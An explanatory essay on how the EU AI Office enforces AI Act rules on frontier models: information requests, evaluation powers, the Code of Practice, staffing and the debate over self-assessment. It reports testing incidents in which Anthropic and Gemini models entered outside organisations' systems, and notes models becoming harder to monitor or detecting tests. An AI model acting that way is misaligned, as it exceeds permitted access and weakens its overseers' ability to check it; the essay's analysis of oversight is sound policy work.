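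The Schatz–Warner bill has stalled. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Cruz was working on his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Sources told Gold that this was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, published principles that also include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

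The treatment of state law may matter as much as the choice between requiring approval before release and giving regulators the power to halt a model. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits that would leave stronger state laws in place. The Institute for Security and Technology worries about timing, because Congress can cancel state laws in a day, while the tests and assessors meant to replace them will take years to build. Until then, a developer could face neither the old rules nor a working version of the new ones.

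## How the EU enforces its rules on general-purpose models

The EU already imposes binding duties on developers of frontier models, and since August 2026 a regulator has been able to order a model off the market. But a developer can release a model without permission, a CE mark or an examination by a notified body. The developer instead assesses the risks, reports its findings to the AI Office and answers the Office's questions. This resembles a manufacturer's self-declaration for a toy train, except that there are few enough model providers for the Office to know which ones to watch. The first round of questions about general-purpose models went to a few dozen companies.

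### What replaces the certificate

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for authorities and for firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the model may pose systemic risks, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Systemic risks include help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of human control.

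| | Hiring tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | Harmonised standards, mostly unfinished | A code of practice, available since 2025 |
| Effect of following them | Presumption of conformity | Helps to show compliance, but no presumption |
| Check before release | The provider's conformity assessment | The provider's risk assessment, which it reports to the AI Office |
| Public sign of compliance | Declaration and CE mark | None |
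| Main supervisor | National authorities | The AI Office |

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen independent experts drafted it in about ten months, with comments from roughly a thousand participants. It is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains. Most relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. When the Code appeared in 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

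Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under the Code, the developer first defines levels of risk and decides which it would not accept. It then tests the model, perhaps by comparing amateurs who use it with amateurs who have only a search engine. If the model helps too much, the developer adds safeguards and tests again. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report with the results and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The Office can ask questions, but the developer doesn't have to wait for its approval.

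The developer therefore sets its own limit, much as the hiring vendor chose a 12-point gap between age groups. The Code partly makes up for this by also requiring independent evaluators to test the model. A developer can skip this outside testing if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

The European Commission (2025) told providers they could rely on the safety chapter to meet their duties on systemic risk. This gives them less protection than a harmonised standard would. In the Omnibus, the European Union confirmed that codes of practice bring no presumption of conformity and removed the Commission's power to approve them through a formal legal act. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

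Following the Code creates no presumption of conformity, which makes the AI Office's job easier because it can simply tell a signatory that its risk assessment was poor. But the Office would struggle to justify fining a developer that had carefully followed the Code, which the Commission itself considers adequate. Disputes will probably be about whether the developer really followed the Code, whose wording often leaves room for judgement.

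### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses with the provider how to assess and reduce risks. It held these talks throughout the first year, before the European Commission could impose fines. The Commission still describes them as the first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

In the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) matches the formal powers to the articles of the AI Act. The table lists these powers from mildest to most severe, with fines last because they can accompany any of the others.

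| Power | Article | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | Demand documents and explanations | More than 30 companies |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model and demand access to it | None |
| Required measures | 93 | Order the provider to comply or to reduce a serious risk | None |
| Market restriction | 93 | Order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
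| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Refusing an information request is an offence in itself, and so is giving a false or incomplete answer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). This applies wherever the company is based, as long as it offers the model in the EU.

The Commission can move on to evaluating a model if it can't judge compliance from the documents, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can hire outside experts to run the tests and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The 60 experts on the Scientific Panel can prompt an evaluation by warning the Office about a particular model.

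Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models even before release, when evaluation would be most useful, but this depends on whether the Act already covers the model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases to the public. According to the Commission guidance in EUbusiness, a provider must notify the Office "without delay" of a model that will count as posing systemic risk, so the Office should at least know which models to ask about.

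Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. The article doesn't set this condition for ordering a model's withdrawal, but a court would be unlikely to accept weaker evidence for the harsher order.

A Commission decision to ban a model would apply in all 27 member states, without the procedure that lets national authorities object to one another's bans. But it would also cut off the banks, hospitals and vendors of hiring software that build on the model. A narrower order would often make more sense. For example, the Commission could stop a model from acting as an autonomous agent but still let people use it to summarise documents.

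On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also said the AI Act was "fully enforced", a considerable exaggeration, since most of its duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models in question were available in the EU, though a recall order would have to specify precisely which model it covered.

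The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that the higher of the two limits on fines applies. For a company with less than €500 million in turnover, that is €15 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, but it might lose more by delaying an important model for several months. The threat of losing the European market therefore matters more to the largest developers than the fine does, provided they believe the Commission would carry out that threat.

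### The first four months

Accounts of the first information requests differ. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission said on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright. Nemko Digital, part of a Norwegian testing company, describes copyright requests to more than 30 companies and a separate set of requests about security.

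The dates differ because the Office sent the letters on 24 August and the Commission confirmed them a week later. The numbers are consistent if more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and a smaller group also received questions about security. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their special duties, which supports this reading. The Commission didn't name the recipients, so outsiders can't check how large the smaller group was.

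The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus rules on AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but if it does, it must not mislead the Office. It must answer a request made by formal decision. Article 91, which covers models, doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of request, so a provider would be unwise to ignore the letter because of its title. Mätzler found the request less simple than its title suggested. He also noticed a change from the first year, when supervision had been very cooperative. The Office now expects providers to have their documents ready.

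The next known step concerned accidents during testing. At a summit in Dublin in October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated this as the first real test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the questions dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face and with an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations. The Office asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. It had already read their voluntary disclosures and found them insufficient.

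By late November, the Commission had followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security, according to a news report that Uuk summarises. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the companies' reports had not given the Office a complete count.

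*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar accident on 18 September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Accounts of the Commission's follow-up questions mention only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission may have contacted Google privately, but if it hasn't, it should ask Google the same questions.

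Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers accidents that happen before a model's release. The Office can ask companies about such accidents without settling this first. If a company refused to answer because it considered its tests exempt, the Commission could fine it, and the company could challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The case would be slow, but the ruling would establish where the exemption ends.

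The Office has also opened three channels for reporting providers. Anyone can use the European Commission's complaint tool to report the provider of an AI system that the Office supervises. Firms that build on another company's model have a separate channel for reporting its provider. People who work with providers can use a confidential whistleblower tool. This tool is probably the most valuable of the three for frontier models, because only an insider is likely to know, for example, that a developer left a bad test result out of its report. Employees in San Francisco can use it too, but they would mostly have to rely on American law if their employer tried to dismiss them for it.

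### Staff and political backing

The AI Office's safety unit is still small. It had 36 people in July, and Uuk cites a New York Times count of about 40 in September, probably for the same unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

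Bank supervision provides a rough benchmark for the AI Office's staffing. The European Central Bank has more than a thousand supervisory staff for about 110 large banks, or roughly ten per bank, and national supervisors help them. If a dozen companies offer models with systemic risk in the EU, the AI Office's 40 people amount to three or four per company. With 160 people, it would have about 13 per company. The comparison favours the AI Office, because it leaves out the decades bank supervisors have had to work out what to look for.

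The Omnibus calls for the AI Office to have "adequate" staff, money and equipment, including enough permanent employees with technical expertise. But this is subject to the normal budget procedure, so the law doesn't guarantee any posts. Fines involving systems the Office supervises go into the EU's general budget rather than to the Office. The Office may recover the costs of its work from a company that broke the rules, but it has to pay for inspections that find nothing wrong out of its own budget.

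Outside experts will fill some of the gap. The European Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to support the testing and evaluation of models, and the Scientific Panel can also help. These experts can improve the tests, but officials still have to read the files, write decisions and defend them in court.

Members of the European Parliament have criticised the Office's pace. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to Yicai. OpenAI did inform the Office, but Benifei's concern is reasonable because the Office depends heavily on companies to report accidents inside their laboratories. Axel Voss, a German conservative from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the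 level" he would like. He considers the Commission's working methods unsuited to such a fast-changing technology, according to Uuk.

Even with more staff, the Commission would still find enforcement politically difficult. It enforces the Act but also negotiates with the United States, whose president opposes international AI rules. In the New York Times account that Uuk summarises, the commissioners had not yet decided whether to step up regulation, partly because doing so might cause economic and geopolitical harm. An official who wants to take an American company's main model off the market would need the support of people who have to weigh that risk. American aviation officials faced a similar problem when they let Boeing's 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash.

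### The chatbot as well as the model

People use general-purpose models through AI systems, such as chat assistants, and the Omnibus has made the AI Office the only supervisor for many of these systems. The rule covers systems from the model developer's own corporate group and any AI system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

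| System | Who supervises the provider |
|---|---|
| A chat assistant from the company that built its model | AI Office |
| A hiring tool from a vendor that licenses another firm's model | National authority |
| A hiring tool from the model developer's subsidiary | AI Office |
| An applicant-ranking feature inside LinkedIn, a very large platform | AI Office, whoever built the model |
| A surgical robot that runs on its maker's own general-purpose model | National authority, because it is a regulated product |
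| Software from the model's developer that helps to run a power grid | National authority, because it is critical infrastructure |

This arrangement makes sense when one company holds the evidence about both the model and the system. But an employer that uses the subsidiary's hiring tool remains under national supervision. If the tool treats older applicants unfairly, the AI Office would have to investigate the provider while a national authority investigates the employer, possibly over the same rejected candidate.

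The AI Office has some powers over AI systems that it lacks over general-purpose models. In cases about systems, it can enter a company's offices in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose penalties for each day of delay, up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. At that rate, the total would exceed a one-off fine of 3% of annual turnover after 219 days. Article 101 provides no daily penalties for models, so a wealthy developer has more to gain from delay in a case about a model.

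The Office might use its inspection of a chatbot to learn about the model it runs on. The Office may use information it collects about a system only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the Act also sets the duties for models. A company would probably object that the Office was getting around the limits on its powers over models, and the Court of Justice would have to decide.

Information gathered under the Digital Services Act is harder to reuse. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so OpenAI has to assess and reduce its risks under that law too. But the Omnibus preamble allows officials to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Uuk cites a proposal by Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, that the two enforcement teams should connect their risk assessments. This would at least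 keep them from reaching contradictory conclusions about the same chatbot.

The Office's new role also makes it responsible for third-party assessments of a few AI systems before release, which notified bodies carry out on the Commission's behalf. These assessments must verify that a system may go on sale in the EU, so they come close to official approval of those systems, but not of the models themselves.

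The arrangement gives the Office its own conflict of interest. If a face-recognition system failed after passing such an assessment, the Office would have to investigate a product whose assessment it was responsible for. It could reduce the problem by having different staff handle complaints and a second notified body repeat the tests.

None of this has happened yet, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. For now, the Office can enforce the bans and the transparency duties against the systems it supervises. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that national representatives discussed pre-market assessment on 17 September, along with enforcement priorities and recent incidents. The rules of procedure are also unfinished. In November, the Future of Life Institute commented on a draft that covers cases about AI systems (*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation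 on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026).

Outsiders benefit because the Office must publish its decisions on violations by these systems and on company promises it makes binding, and must name the companies. Compliance talks about models leave no such record, so although they may well produce improvements, other developers learn nothing from them about what the Office considers unacceptable.

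### Whether providers' own statements are enough

In November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for instance about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

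There is a good case for letting the developer make the first assessment. Methods for testing frontier models change from month to month, so a certifier using a checklist only a few months old could miss what a new model can do. The developer has the model long before anyone else and knows how it was trained. The Code also took only ten months to write, while most of the standards for high-risk systems remain unfinished after more than three years. If frontier developers had to wait for standards and notified bodies, they would probably have no binding duties today.

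Bank supervisors also accept a kind of self-assessment. Large banks may calculate their risks with their own models, because nobody else knows their loans as well. This works because the supervisor examines and approves the models first and can send inspectors into the bank to check the figures.

The AI Office could check some figures with little effort. Suppose a provider states that training its model took 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Office asks for the data-centre records, which show that 10,000 chips ran for 30 days, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That comes to slightly more than 10²⁵ operations, so the provider would have to explain the difference.

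Test results take more work to check. If a provider misstates the results of ten of its 60 reported tests, and the Office repeats ten of the 60 chosen at random, it would have an 86% chance of including at least one of the false results. It would need access to the same version of the model and enough detail to reproduce each test. The bigger problem is a test that the provider never ran, either because it didn't think of it or because it didn't want to know the result. Repeating the reported tests can't reveal that, so the Office also needs some tests of its own, or independent evaluators who are free to choose theirs.

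The first months of enforcement support the signatories to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed information about their accidents, but the Office found it insufficient, so voluntary disclosure isn't enough. But the Office noticed the gaps and asked about them, which is how supervised self-assessment should work. The weakness is that the answer to a questionnaire is another statement by the provider. As frontier models become harder to monitor, even an honest provider can be less certain that its answer is complete.

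An official evaluation carries the risks of theft and of a model that detects the test. The Office's tests could also be worse than the developer's, and a clean result might then reassure people too much. These risks are reasons to evaluate carefully and publish the limits of the results, but they don't justify relying on questionnaires alone.

The signatories don't need a new law for most of what they want, since Article 92 already allows the Commission to test models and hire experts to help. Self-assessment and verification can also coexist. With 40 people, the Office can't check every claim about every release, but it could start with one model that was involved in the summer's incidents. It would learn how much access it needs and how long an evaluation takes, and other developers would have reason to expect that someone might repeat their tests.
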